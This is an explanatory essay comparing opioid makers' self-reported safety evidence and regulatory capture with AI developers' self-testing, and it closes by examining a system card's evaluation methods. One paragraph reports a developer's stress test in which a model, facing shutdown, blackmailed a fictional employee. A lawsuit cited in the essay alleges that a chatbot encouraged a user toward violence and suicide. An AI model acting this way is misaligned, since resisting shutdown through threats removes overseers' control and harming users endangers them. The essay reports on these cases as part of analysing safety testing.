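# Manufacturer safety claims and regulatory capture in the opioid crisis as a warning for AI

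## The opioid crisis, its regulators and the comparison with AI

The opioid crisis is the rise in addiction and overdose deaths that began in the United States in the late 1990s, after doctors started prescribing opioid painkillers far more widely. Opioids are drugs, such as morphine and oxycodone, that act on the body's opioid receptors. Purdue Pharma, the family-owned maker of OxyContin, told doctors that its product carried little risk of addiction, and other manufacturers sold their opioids in similar ways. Federal agencies took years to respond. Since 2025, the head of an AI company, several lawyers and a psychiatrist have cited this history as a warning about artificial intelligence, a field where companies test the safety of their own products and decide when to release them.

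### What opioids do

Opioid receptors sit on nerve cells in the brain, the spinal cord and the gut. A drug that binds to them dampens pain and often causes a feeling of well-being. It also slows breathing, and an overdose kills by stopping it.

Someone who takes an opioid every day soon develops tolerance, which means they need a larger dose for the same relief. Tolerance fades after a break, so a person who goes back to an old dose after some weeks without the drug can die of an overdose. Physical dependence is the body's adaptation to the drug, and it causes withdrawal when the person stops, with cramps, sweating, diarrhoea and sleeplessness. Patients who take opioids daily for long enough can expect some physical dependence, and doctors manage it by lowering the dose slowly.

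Addiction is compulsive drug use despite harm. Doctors diagnose opioid use disorder when a patient shows at least two of eleven signs within a year, including craving, failed attempts to cut down and neglect of work or family. Tolerance and withdrawal are also signs, but they do not count if the patient takes the drug as prescribed under medical supervision. A cancer patient on morphine can therefore be physically dependent without being addicted.

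### From pills to fentanyl

OxyContin is a tablet that releases oxycodone, an opioid first made in 1916, over 12 hours. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it in December 1995, and Purdue began selling it in 1996. Patients could take two tablets a day instead of taking older oxycodone pills every few hours. Each tablet therefore held more of the drug than an ordinary pill, and anyone who crushed it could get the whole amount at once. *Pills and the damage done* (McDonald, Eide and colleagues, 2024) recounts that Purdue nevertheless advertised OxyContin as "less prone to abuse".

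Opioid prescribing rose until about 2012. Bloomberg Law's *AI Chatbots Raise Risks of Opioid-Style Litigation Over Suicides* (2026) gives the rate at that point as 81.3 prescriptions per 100 people. Public-health researchers usually divide the deaths into three waves. Prescription pills drove the first. The second began in 2010, when heroin deaths started to climb, the same year Purdue replaced the original OxyContin with a tablet that was harder to crush. The third began around 2013, when illegally made fentanyl, a synthetic opioid roughly fifty times as strong as heroin, reached American cities and deaths rose almost at once, according to McDonald and colleagues.

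By then doctors had started to prescribe fewer opioids. *Dynamics of combatting market-driven epidemics* (Rimányi, Quick and colleagues, 2024) reports that opioid prescriptions fell by 62% between 2011 and 2022. Overdose deaths rose for most of those years because the supply had moved to the illegal market. Annual overdose deaths from all drugs combined grew by about 520% between 1999 and 2023, according to *About Overdose Prevention*, from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). About 69% of the deaths in 2023 involved synthetic opioids, mainly illegal fentanyl.

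The toll has since dropped sharply. Becker's Behavioral Health's *US drug overdose deaths drop for 3rd consecutive year* lists CDC estimates of 110,393 deaths in 2022, 81,313 in 2024 and 69,973 in 2025. Of the 2025 deaths, 44,564 involved opioids, or about 120 a day. The 2025 data are provisional, according to CDC's *U.S. Overdose Deaths Decrease for Third Consecutive Year in 2025* (2026). CDC (2026) predicts 67,798 deaths from all drugs for the twelve months to March 2026, 12.3% fewer than a year earlier. However, reported deaths rose in 430 counties over the same period, according to *U.S. drug overdose deaths falling, CDC estimates, but some areas still struggling* (Jennings, 2026).

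None of these totals measures how many deaths OxyContin caused. Most people who die of an opioid overdose today have taken illegally made fentanyl, so economists have had to estimate separately how many of the later deaths OxyContin led to.

### What the FDA and the DEA control

The FDA decides whether a company may sell a drug. The company pays for and runs the trials, then submits the data. FDA staff review the data and can refuse approval, ask for more trials or order post-marketing studies, which follow a drug's effects once it is on sale.

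The FDA also approves the label, the prescribing text that states the drug's uses, doses and risks. A company may promote only what the label supports, but doctors may prescribe an approved drug for conditions the label doesn't mention, because the FDA does not regulate medical practice. The label's wording is therefore commercially valuable, and one favourable sentence can support a national sales campaign, as a sentence about abuse did for OxyContin.

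The FDA generally does not approve advertisements aimed at doctors before they run. The company files them when it starts using them, and the agency objects afterwards if it finds a problem. McDonald and colleagues note that in 2003, seven years after OxyContin's launch, the FDA sent Purdue a warning letter about marketing materials that omitted or minimised the drug's safety risks.

The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), a law-enforcement agency within the Justice Department, controls who may handle opioids and how much of them companies may make. Manufacturers, wholesalers, pharmacies and prescribing doctors must all register with it. The DEA places drugs in schedules according to their medical use and potential for abuse. Oxycodone is in Schedule II, the strictest class for drugs that doctors may prescribe. The DEA also sets a yearly production quota for drugs in this class, which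 is supposed to match legitimate need. In 2013 it allowed a record 153,750,000 grams of oxycodone, according to Bloomberg Law. That is enough for about 15 billion 10-milligram tablets, or nearly 50 for every person in the country. The DEA cut the quota sharply a few years later.

### How an AI model reaches the public

A frontier AI developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models, has a shorter process for releasing a new model. Its own staff run safety evaluations, which test whether the model can do, or tends to do, something harmful. It may also invite a third party to test the model, usually on terms the developer sets. Managers compare the results with the company's own safety policy and decide whether to release the model. The company then publishes a system card, which reports the evaluations, and makes the model available to customers, often on the same day.

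Anthropic, for example, tests its own Claude models for safety. Its Frontier Red Team examines each new version for the damage it could do, with special attention to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*. In one stress test, staff gave Claude control of an email account at a fictional company. The emails revealed that the company was about to shut Claude down and that the one employee who could prevent it was having an affair. Claude threatened to expose him. Anthropic, which had designed and run the test itself, published the result, along with its finding that almost all the popular models it tested from other companies also resorted to blackmail. It later reported that it had changed Claude and that the model no longer resorted to blackmail.

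Drug companies also run their own trials, but FDA reviewers see the data before anyone can buy the drug, and they can refuse approval. The United States has no general approval step for AI models. No agency approves the wording of a system card or holds the company's marketing to it, although the ordinary law against deceptive advertising applies. CBS News observed in November 2025 that Congress had passed no law requiring commercial developers to test for safety. Insurance Business' *AI must be blocked until independently audited, says Anthropic chief* reported that President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 encouraged companies to share models with government testers but made nothing compulsory. At the state level, Rogelberg (2026), in *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’*, counts 38 states that have passed AI transparency or safety measures.

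### Who has compared AI companies with opioid makers

The best-known comparison came from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who told the CBS programme *60 Minutes* in November 2025 that AI companies could end up like the cigarette and opioid companies, which knew of dangers and did not talk about them. He was comparing the companies' silence, and did not claim that chatbots act on people as opioids do or that any particular AI company was hiding a known harm. In June 2026 he called for compulsory third-party testing and for a government power to block models that present unacceptable risks, according to the Miami Herald's *Anthropic CEO says government should be able to block new models*. These measures would bring AI regulation much closer to the way the FDA treats drugs. In September he said of AI's risks that "for too long the industry lied", in an interview published as CBS News'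 *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026).

Because Amodei sells the product he warns about, some critics call his warnings "safety theater", a charge he denies. Rogelberg reports that after Anthropic described an AI-run cyberattack, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the people behind such warnings of wanting "regulatory capture", so that the law would drive out openly available models.

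Lawyers draw a different lesson, about liability. Hayden Miller, a partner at the firm Brown Rudnick, wrote in Bloomberg Law that opioid makers looked safe from mass litigation in 2012. Courts consolidated 64 cases in 2017, more than 3,000 followed, and several large defendants went bankrupt. Miller thinks lawsuits over suicides after chatbot conversations could grow in the same way. He begins with *Gavalas v. Google*, in which the plaintiff alleges that Google's chatbot Gemini encouraged a user to plan a mass attack and then to kill himself. Miller also cites the DEA's 2013 quota as a sign that the federal government once favoured opioids as it now favours AI. That part of his argument is weak, because a quota is meant to estimate medical need, and an agency can overestimate need without backing an industry. According to a commentary in the National Law Review, the "opioid playbook" is among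 the forerunners of AI litigation, and a California court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI in February 2026.

In *New Addiction Lawsuits May Be Best Bet to Tame Big AI*, the psychiatrist Allen Frances argues that lawsuits restrained tobacco and opioid companies after lobbying had left the government unable to, and that only lawsuits are likely to restrain AI companies. The opioid dates fit this argument poorly. By Rimányi and colleagues' count, prescriptions peaked in 2011, six years before the opioid cases were consolidated. The researchers attribute the decline to strong evidence of harm, alarm among doctors and an authoritative public-health voice. Frances also writes that President Trump has blocked all federal and local regulation of AI, but the state laws contradict this.

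Some who draw the comparison acknowledge its limits. Dov Grunschlag, the lawyer whom Frances interviews, says that opioids are addictive by nature and social media platforms are addictive by design. He treats AI as a further step away and says the social media verdicts may or may not serve as precedents for it. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) used tobacco and oil companies as cautionary cases in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which California's governor requested. They added that they did not mean to suggest that AI companies share those industries' motives or will follow the same path. They also noted that many AI companies have themselves spoken of the need for transparency; Purdue gave its regulators no comparable warning about its own product.

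### What counts as regulatory capture

LeCun's accusation and the usual story of the opioid regulators both rest on the idea of regulatory capture, in which an industry acts to turn regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. The classic statement of the idea is the economist George Stigler's "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971), which argues that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A government can pay subsidies, keep out new competitors or hold back substitutes, which a firm cannot do for itself. A handful of firms that each stand to gain a great deal will pay for lobbying, while the millions who bear the cost each lose only a little and seldom organise.

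In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian of economic policy David Moss set a test for claims of capture. Anyone alleging capture must state what the public interest required, show that policy moved away from it towards the industry's interest, and show that the industry sought this shift and did enough to bring it about. This test is stricter than a loose reading of Stigler, which treats any rule that a company likes as proof of capture.

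In judging whether the DEA's 2013 oxycodone quota reflected capture, the benchmark would be the amount that patients needed, and the shift would be the excess over that amount. Even a huge excess would not establish capture without evidence that manufacturers worked to obtain it, because the DEA might have misjudged demand. An agency may also act late either because it is captured or because it does not yet know enough. Rimányi and colleagues compared cigarettes, sugar and prescription opioids and found that one to five decades passed between the first suspicion of harm and the peak of consumption, with much of that time spent gathering sufficient evidence.

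Regulatory capture can also make rules either stricter or weaker. LeCun fears strict rules that large companies can afford to follow but their rivals cannot, which is close to what Stigler described. In the opioid case, critics suspect that industry pressure kept the rules weak, which Carpenter calls corrosive capture. People accuse AI companies, sometimes the same one, of both kinds of capture, and each accusation needs its own evidence.

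The quality of that evidence varies greatly, so claims about AI companies need grading. A mechanism is *documented* when it is established by records or data, such as internal emails released by a court or measurements others can check. It is *alleged* when litigants or insiders assert it but nobody has yet tested the assertion, as with the account of Gemini's conduct in *Gavalas*. It is *not shown* when good evidence is missing, though it may still happen.

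An allegation can later become a documented claim. In 2001, Purdue executives told a House of Representatives hearing that they had received no data suggesting misuse of OxyContin. The claim that Purdue knew of misuse was then an allegation. It is now documented, because internal company documents that have since become public contradict the executives' testimony, as Rimányi and colleagues point out.

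## How opioid makers shaped the evidence on safety

OxyContin went on sale in 1996 with a sentence in its FDA-approved label that no study of the drug supported. According to the label, delayed absorption, which the tablets provided, "is believed to reduce the abuse liability of a drug", meaning how likely people are to take it for its psychological effects. Purdue's sales staff relied on the sentence until the FDA removed it in July 2001. *Declaration of Christopher J. Stanley* (Stanley, 2019) reproduces the whole label as an exhibit for Richard Sackler, one of Purdue's owners. Just before the sentence on delayed absorption, the label described OxyContin's abuse liability as similar to morphine's and oxycodone products as common targets for people who abuse drugs.

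### The reasoning behind the label's claim

When a drug reaches the brain quickly, the user feels a rush, which is much of what makes people want the drug again. Pharmacologists therefore had good reason to expect less of a rush from a tablet that releases oxycodone over 12 hours, because it raises the level in the blood gradually. Purdue listed six publications in support of this idea in its written answers to reporters, published as Marketplace's *Purdue Pharma L.P. Response* (2017). At least three dealt with sedatives such as diazepam and alprazolam. One 1993 paper concerned opioids and suggested that controlled-release versions might have a lower potential for abuse. None of the six is a study of OxyContin, and all came out before it went on sale.

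John Jenkins, who ran the FDA's Office of New Drugs, told the Senate that Purdue had sold MS Contin, a slow-release morphine tablet, for many years without significant reports of abuse. He said the agency therefore expected OxyContin to have less abuse potential "when taken properly" (*Statement by John K. Jenkins, M.D.*, 2002).

The theory holds only if someone swallows the tablet whole. Severino, Shadfar and colleagues (2018) report in *Pain Therapy Guided by Purpose and Perspective* that crushing could extract 68% of a tablet's oxycodone, and that this was known when the drug was launched. At that rate, a 40-milligram tablet yields about 27 milligrams at once, more than five ordinary 5-milligram pills.

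The FDA knew that crushing the tablets was dangerous. The label, which claimed in one section that the slow release reduced abuse, warned in another, in capital letters, that broken, chewed or crushed tablets could release a potentially toxic dose. Jenkins testified that the agency had not foreseen that crushing tablets to snort or inject them would become widespread. But the warning also showed readers how to defeat the slow release, and Brillient Corporation's *External Review of FDA Regulation of Opioid Analgesics* (2023), which the FDA commissioned, cites a 2003 government audit that raised the possibility that the warning had helped to spread the practice.

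Purdue could have tested the claim. In a typical abuse-liability study, volunteers who have used drugs recreationally take the new drug, an older one and a placebo on different days, without knowing which is which, and rate how much they like each. A fair test of OxyContin would have included crushed tablets. Robert Reder, formerly Purdue's vice-president for medical affairs, testified in 2003 that he knew of no such study, by Purdue or anyone else, comparing OxyContin with ordinary oxycodone. He said none was needed because the law already recognised OxyContin's potential for abuse by classing it as a Schedule II drug. But if Schedule II status settled the matter, Purdue had no basis for implying on the label that OxyContin was any less open to abuse than other Schedule II drugs.

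### Who wrote the sentence

Nobody has established who wrote the sentence. Marketplace's *How one sentence helped set off the opioid crisis* (2017) traced its history through files from a West Virginia lawsuit, some of which had been sealed for 13 years. A draft label from December 1994 does not contain the sentence. In March 1995 Purdue received a report it had commissioned on how to sell OxyContin for non-cancer pain, based on focus groups with about 40 doctors. The report recommended clinical studies in patients with such pain, since proof of a lower risk of abuse could greatly increase long-term sales. Purdue ran no such studies before the launch, but by August 1995 the sentence had appeared among the tracked changes in a draft that Purdue sent back to the FDA.

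Reder testified that, as best he could recall, somebody at the FDA had added the sentence unprompted. In another deposition he acknowledged writing the words "delayed absorption" into a draft, though he thought he was on the phone with the agency at the time. Curtis Wright, who led the FDA's review and later took a job at Purdue, did not remember who wrote the sentence and called it "an extremely weak statement about a class of drugs". Purdue maintains that the FDA suggested the sentence and that the focus groups had no influence on it.

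The timing is suggestive, but it cannot settle who wrote the sentence, because the company and the agency were exchanging drafts throughout those eight months. The lack of evidence for the sentence is much better documented than its authorship. Reder agreed under oath that Purdue had given the FDA no study showing a reduced abuse liability, and Purdue says the FDA never asked for one. A lawyer's question to Reder also indicates that this reassurance replaced a statement that Purdue had not studied the abuse liability of the controlled-release form.

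### What the approval trials tested

Purdue's general defence is that the FDA approved OxyContin on unusually strong evidence. In a statement issued before a critical television report, Purdue Pharma (2019) counted 24 studies with more than 700 patients: six well-controlled clinical studies, four other clinical studies, and 14 pharmacokinetic studies, which measure how the body absorbs and clears a drug. The psychiatrist Andrew Kolodny (2020) writes in *How FDA Failures Contributed to the Opioid Crisis* that only one study was adequate and well controlled, a two-week trial in people with osteoarthritis, although the FDA generally requires two such studies. Kolodny has been an expert witness for states and counties suing opioid makers, so neither count comes from a neutral party. Jenkins gave the Senate a third figure of two trials.

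The label's summary of the trials accounts for much of the disagreement. It describes six double-blind trials, which matches Purdue's count, and their patients add up to 713:

- three trials in 341 cancer patients and one in 57 patients with back pain, all comparing OxyContin with ordinary oxycodone
- one trial that gave 182 patients a single dose after surgery
- one trial that compared repeated doses of OxyContin with a placebo, in 133 patients with osteoarthritis

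The comparisons with ordinary oxycodone found the two forms about equally effective. This finding is useful for cancer pain, where doctors already relied on opioids. It is much less useful for chronic pain from other causes, because two drugs can perform equally well when neither helps much, and only a placebo group would reveal this. The only placebo-controlled evidence on repeated use came from the osteoarthritis trial.

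Two weeks of that evidence supported a label that allowed very broad use, covering moderate to severe pain that called for an opioid for "more than a few days". The label set no upper limit on the length of treatment, as Purdue itself has pointed out, and it advised doctors to reassess patients every 6 to 12 months. In a 2025 press release, the FDA conceded that it had approved OxyContin without data supporting long-term use in many of the patient groups that later received it.

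Trials this short could not have measured addiction either. The label's side effects include constipation, in 23% of patients, and euphoria, in between 1% and 5%, but not addiction. Kolodny notes that the FDA does not require companies to check trial participants for opioid use disorder when a study ends. A company can therefore truthfully report that its trials found no addiction even if nobody checked for it.

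### How a five-sentence letter became proof

The 1995 label also described "iatrogenic" addiction, meaning addiction caused by medical treatment, as "very rare" when doctors used opioids legitimately for pain. The label gave no source, but the idea was already circulating widely in medicine, based on a few publications that could not support it.

The most influential piece of evidence was a 1980 letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Jane Porter and Hershel Jick, of a drug-surveillance programme at Boston University, had searched the records of 39,946 hospital patients. Among the 11,882 who had received at least one opioid, they found four reasonably well documented cases of addiction in patients with no history of it, or about one in 3,000.

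The letter was defensible as a remark about hospital care. But its total included patients who had received only a single dose, and hospital staff controlled the doses. Nobody followed the patients after they went home, and a case of addiction was counted only if a doctor or nurse had written it in the file. The letter therefore could not show what happens when people take opioids at home for months.

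According to Severino and colleagues, Purdue based its claim that addiction affected fewer than 1% of pain patients on this letter and one other study. For that study, Perry and Heidrich sent questionnaires to burn units and relied on what the staff remembered. They reported no addiction among 10,000 burn patients.

Portenoy and Foley (1986) reviewed a more relevant group, 38 people who took opioids for chronic pain that was not due to cancer. BuzzFeed News' *How 2 Science Papers From The ‘80s Helped Spark The Opioid Crisis* quotes their conclusion that the treatment was "safe, salutary and more humane" for patients with no history of addiction, and reports that the paper was later cited more than 500 times. Severino and colleagues summarise the study as finding no abuse among the 38. Even if that is right, the sample was too small to show that addiction is rare. If 7% of such patients became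 addicted, a group of 38 would still contain no cases about one time in sixteen. Before OxyContin's launch, a 1992 review by Fishbain and colleagues had already found higher rates, between 3.2% and 18.9%, in studies of chronic pain patients.

In *A 1980 Letter on the Risk of Opioid Addiction* (2017), Leung and colleagues examined how later authors cited Porter and Jick's letter. They found 608 citations up to March 2017, and two reviewers independently judged how each one presented the letter. Of these, 439 (72%) used the letter as evidence that addiction was rare in patients treated with opioids. The Washington Times (2017) reports that 491 (81%) left out the hospital setting. Citations more than doubled in 1996, the year OxyContin reached the market, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *A cautionary tale*.

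Some of the misreading was probably due to laziness. Mark Sullivan, a pain specialist at the University of Washington, told BuzzFeed News that the error lasted because the journal was prestigious and the letter was hard to find before journals went online. Kolodny told the same outlet that nobody would have paid attention to the 1980s papers without the later push to change how doctors prescribed. The jump in 1996 fits Kolodny's view but does not prove that Purdue caused the jump, since others were also arguing at the time that doctors undertreated pain.

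According to WNYC's *Doctor Who Wrote 1980 Letter On Painkillers*, Leung and colleagues concluded that the citations had contributed to the crisis by calming doctors' fears about addiction. Their study could not test this because they counted citations and did not measure prescribing. The study does show that a claim can become standard in a medical literature even when most papers repeating it omit the one fact that limits it.

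The manufacturers did not write Porter and Jick's letter, and Jick has said he regrets its effects. Purdue presented the letter's finding about hospital patients as though it applied to the company's own customers. When the FDA revised the label in 2001, the new text stated that there were no data to "establish the true incidence rate of addiction in chronic pain patients".

### Trials that keep only the patients who respond

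Makers of later opioids did have to run longer trials, usually of 12 weeks. From 2006, when it approved a long-acting form of the opioid oxymorphone, the FDA accepted a design for them called enriched enrolment with randomised withdrawal. In an ordinary drug trial, the researchers assign patients at random to the drug or a placebo at the outset and compare everyone who started. An enriched-enrolment trial puts a selection stage first:

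1. Everyone takes the opioid for about four to six weeks, and everyone knows it. The researchers raise each patient's dose until it works.
2. Patients who cannot tolerate the drug, or whose pain does not improve enough, leave the trial.
3. The researchers randomly assign the remaining patients either to stay on the opioid or to switch to a placebo, usually with a gradual reduction in dose. From here on, neither patients nor researchers are supposed to know who is taking what.
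4. At the end, the researchers compare pain in the two groups.

An invented example shows how this affects the result. Suppose 1,000 people with chronic back pain start the opioid. In the first six weeks, 250 stop because of side effects and 150 because the drug does not help enough. That leaves 600, of whom 300 stay on the opioid and 300 switch to the placebo. Twelve weeks later, 180 people in the opioid group and 90 in the placebo group have good pain relief.

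The company can now report that 60% of patients did well on its drug, twice the rate on the placebo. Neither figure includes the 400 people who dropped out early. If all 600 remaining patients had stayed on the opioid and done equally well, 360 would have ended with good relief, or 36% of the people who started.

Withdrawal also distorts the comparison. Many patients are physically dependent by then, and stopping an opioid can make people more sensitive to pain. Suppose 60 of the 300 placebo patients did badly only because of withdrawal. Without it, 150 of the 300 would have had good relief.

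| | Stayed on the opioid | Switched to placebo | Apparent benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good relief, as the trial measures it | 180 of 300 (60%) | 90 of 300 (30%) | 30 points |
| Good relief if nobody had withdrawal | 180 of 300 (60%) | 150 of 300 (50%) | 10 points |

In this example, withdrawal makes the drug's benefit look three times as large as it is. The true advantage is 10 percentage points, which is 60 of the 600 people who responded to the drug, or 6% of the original 1,000. Patients in withdrawal may also guess that they are on the placebo, which can affect how they rate their pain.

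Kolodny agrees with critics who call the method "cooking the books", for both of these reasons. It is uncertain how much withdrawal inflates the results of real trials, and reducing the dose more slowly should shrink the effect. The method certainly leaves out early dropouts, because its design requires it.

### The FDA's case for the design

The FDA has defended enriched enrolment mainly on practical grounds. Elizabeth Kilgore, an FDA medical officer, compared it with the alternatives for an advisory committee in *FDA's Perspective on the Proposed Protocol Intended To Fulfill Postmarketing Requirement* (2023). Kilgore called an ordinary placebo-controlled trial the "gold standard" and said it carries less risk that patients will guess their treatment. But few people in severe pain will agree to a year in which they may get a placebo, and many who do will leave. If far more patients leave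 the placebo group than the opioid group, randomisation no longer keeps the two groups comparable. Enriched enrolment attracts patients because everyone gets an adequate dose of the opioid first.

This argument has some support from experience. The FDA had required manufacturers to run a long-term trial of whether opioids keep working and whether they eventually make pain worse. The first attempt ended in 2018 because it could not recruit enough patients, according to Citeline's *Opioid Long-Term Effectiveness*. The design also tests whether a patient who is doing well on an opioid should keep taking it, which is a decision doctors face in practice.

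The design does not show whether to start opioid treatment. Kilgore listed this among its disadvantages, along with the risk that patients would work out which treatment they were on. She also acknowledged that the agency had little controlled data beyond 12 weeks and had historically assumed that a drug that worked for 12 weeks would keep working.

In 2023 the manufacturers proposed a replacement trial that again used enriched enrolment. Patients would take the opioid for about 42 weeks before randomisation, leaving about 10 weeks for the blinded comparison. The National Center for Health Research objected that the dose reduction, which would last at most eight weeks, was too short to prevent severe withdrawal. A patient whose dose was reduced over the full eight weeks would spend only about two weeks fully on the placebo.

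The FDA's outside advisers were divided. FDA's *Final Summary Minutes of the Anesthetic and Analgesic Drugs Advisory Committee Meeting* (2023) record that several thought the trial's design suited its purpose, though they acknowledged that it addressed a very narrow question about a narrow group of patients. Some wanted to follow patients longer after the dose reduction, until any withdrawal had passed. One mainly worried that the trial would underestimate the risks.

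Kolodny traces the FDA's choice to private meetings held by the Initiative on Methods, Measurement, and Pain Assessment in Clinical Trials (IMMPACT). Drug companies paid up to $35,000 each to attend and discuss trial methods with FDA officials. Emails about these meetings became public in 2013 and caused an outcry, but the agency continued to accept the design.

This evidence is incomplete by Carpenter and Moss's test for regulatory capture. The companies clearly bought access to the people who set the standards for their trials, and the resulting standard suited them. But the evidence does not show that the meetings influenced the FDA's decision, since the recruitment problem gave the agency an independent reason to choose the same method. The arrangement was still bad even if it changed nothing, because patients and independent critics had no comparable way to put their case, and outsiders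 could not check which arguments had persuaded the agency.

### What the FDA-ordered studies found

In 2013 the FDA began to require makers of extended-release and long-acting opioids to study the risks of long-term use. Its advisers received results from two large studies in May 2025, almost 30 years after OxyContin's approval. A consortium of the manufacturers carried out the studies, but FDA (2025) explains that the researchers fixed their methods in advance and the agency reviewed the plans. Both studies were observational, meaning they followed patients in ordinary care and had no placebo group.

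Study 3033-1 recruited patients between 2017 and 2021 and followed them for a year. One group of 978 had recently started an extended-release or long-acting opioid. Another 1,244 had recently started long-term use of any Schedule II opioid, with prescriptions covering at least 70 of the previous 90 days. For each problem, the researchers counted only new cases and excluded patients who already had it.

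They measured misuse and abuse by questionnaire. Misuse meant taking the drug for a medical purpose but not as directed, such as taking extra pills for pain. Abuse meant taking it for its psychological effect. To measure addiction, interviewers looked for moderate-to-severe opioid use disorder, which requires at least four of the standard diagnostic criteria.

| New cases within 12 months | Started an extended-release or long-acting opioid | Started long-term use of any Schedule II opioid |
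|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 22.8% | 21.6% |
| Abuse | 9.4% | 8.6% |
| Addiction, standard criteria | 5.8% | 3.4% |
| Addiction, pain-adjusted criteria | 1.4% | 1.6% |

The last two rows describe the same patients. Under the pain-adjusted criteria, most signs of addiction counted only if the patient gave a reason other than pain for the opioid use involved. A patient who kept taking more opioids than intended because of back pain could meet the standard criteria but not the adjusted ones. There is a case for the adjustment, because undertreated pain can look like addiction. But it cuts the rate among patients on extended-release opioids to about a quarter, so anyone quoting a single figure from this study needs to say which definition it uses.

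Study 3033-2 used insurance and death records for 220,249 patients who had started long-term opioid use between 2006 and 2016. Within five years, about 1.5% of patients in three of the four health plans had an opioid overdose, compared with 4.1% in the fourth, a Medicaid programme for people on low incomes. About 17% of these first overdoses were fatal. Higher starting doses were associated with higher risk.

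The overdose figures could be too high or too low. Some of the overdoses may have involved heroin or illegal fentanyl, sometimes long after the prescription ended. But the researchers excluded anyone with a recent overdose and could not count overdoses that a bystander reversed without a doctor. They also lost track of about 80% of patients within the five years. The advocacy group Public Citizen questioned the finding that overdose rates seemed highest in the first three months. FDA reviewers suggested that the most vulnerable patients might overdose early, leaving a less vulnerable group. Public Citizen thought the agency's explanations tended to treat the danger as short-lived, even though tolerance and withdrawal are known to create risk later.

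Porter and Jick found four cases of addiction among 11,882 patients, or 0.034%. The addiction rates in study 3033-1 are about 40 to 170 times as high, depending on the group and the definition. Porter and Jick looked at hospital patients, some of whom had received a single dose, and searched their files for addiction that staff had happened to record. The later researchers chose patients who had been taking opioids for months and interviewed them about specific symptoms. Because the methods differed, the gap does not mean that Porter and Jick miscounted by that factor.

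The patients' histories also differed. Porter and Jick counted addiction only in patients with no record of it. In study 3033-1, about 30% of patients had a history of a disorder involving a substance other than opioids or nicotine, and that history was the strongest and most consistent predictor of problems. These differences make the comparison a poor test of the 1980 letter. It is still a good test of how Purdue used the letter, because the long-term patients in the FDA studies are much more like the people for whom Purdue was promoting OxyContin than Porter and Jick's patients were.

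Even the new addiction rates may be too low, because they include only patients who completed the interview at 12 months. They exclude anyone who had died or lost contact by then, much as an enriched-enrolment trial excludes early dropouts. Kolodny cites research in which as many as 41% of long-term patients met the criteria for opioid use disorder. That figure is not directly comparable, since it includes mild cases and people who already had the disorder.

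On 31 July 2025 the FDA ordered manufacturers to add the results of both studies to the labels of opioid painkillers, strengthen the warnings about high doses, and delete the phrase "extended treatment period", which doctors could take to mean that long-term use had proved safe and effective. Worst Pills, Best Pills, a consumer publication, complained that the changes would appear deep inside long documents instead of in the boxed warning at the top, and doubted that many people would read them. The FDA acknowledged that it still had no adequate and well-controlled studies of whether opioids work in the long term, and said it was requiring a randomised trial.

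## How AI developers test their own models and report the results

Opioid makers ran their own trials under a regulator that could order more, while an AI developer in the United States largely decides for itself which safety tests to run. Anthropic did so for Claude Fable 5.1, which it released on 1 September 2026 with a system card of more than 200 pages. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations in-house, according to its *System Card* (2026). It has since announced a successor (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), but the Fable 5.1 card describes the test methods in enough detail for a reader to follow a single test from start to finish.

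The test measures how often the model helps with harmful requests. Before publishing the result, Anthropic had to decide which risks to test, how to draw out the behaviour, what counted as a good result and how to word the finding. It also hired outsiders for related tests. Its commercial interest could have influenced any of these decisions.

### Choosing the risk

Anthropic took its test topics from its Usage Policy, the company's rules on what customers may do with Claude. In the simplest test, it sends the model single messages in 16 policy areas and seven languages, then measures the share of replies that do not help with harm. In a longer version, Anthropic's policy experts give an imaginary user a persona, a goal and tactics, and an older Claude model plays that user for a whole conversation.

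A company that chooses which risks to cover may neglect harms caused by heavy use of its product. Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, ran a keyword search on the documents that seven developers published between 2022 and 2025. Hate speech, dangerous content and malicious use came up regularly, but addiction and the loss of users' own skills received much less attention. They suggest, as their own interpretation, that commercial incentives may partly explain the gap, and that slow psychological harms are also harder to detect than violent images. Their search recorded only whether a topic appeared, so it cannot show how well a company tested for anything.

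Developers now test for some of these harms. Anthropic's card reports tests on suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes one on emotional reliance, meaning dependence on a chatbot for comfort or company that harms the user's life or relationships. A simulated user holds a long conversation with the model, and OpenAI reports the share of the model's messages that comply with company policy. Because no real users take part, the test can't show whether people who talk to the model every day become dependent on it. Similarly, OxyContin's two-week osteoarthritis trial was too short to measure addiction.

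### Drawing out the behaviour

Elicitation is the effort to get a model to show what it can do. Weak elicitation can make a dangerous model look safe, so a developer could get a reassuring result by not trying very hard.

A model that refuses to answer looks less capable than it is, so Anthropic ran several of its biological and chemical weapons tests on an earlier version of its model that it had trained to help with anything. The results still depended on the tester. Two chemistry experts rated the model's help as comparable to that of a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0 out of 4.

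Anthropic's results on the harmful-request test depended heavily on which version of the product it tested. On claude.ai, its own chat service, Anthropic puts standing safety instructions before every conversation. Other businesses build on Claude through an interface called the API and can write their own instructions. Anthropic tested the model both ways, with no instructions for the API, and published both results. Replies to harmful single messages were harmless 94.67% of the time on the API and 99.53% of the time on claude.ai, so the failure rate was about 11 times as high on the API. A company that wanted to make its model look safer could have published only the claude.ai figure.

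Neither result includes the separate filters and monitoring that Anthropic applies to the public version, so some of these failures would have been blocked in practice.

### Setting the pass mark

Anthropic sets no pass mark for the harmful-request test. It compares each model with earlier Claude models, and a worse result does not by itself block a release.

Some of the weapons tests have numerical benchmarks. Anthropic treats a score above 0.80 on two long virology tasks as notable, and the model scored 0.81 and 0.87. The company concluded that the model might significantly help someone with basic scientific training make a known weapon, and released the public version with extra safeguards. Anthropic doesn't use a single score for its more serious threshold, which is whether the model can replace rare experts in developing new weapons. It weighed expert ratings and other evidence, and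 judged "with some uncertainty" that the model did not reach that threshold.

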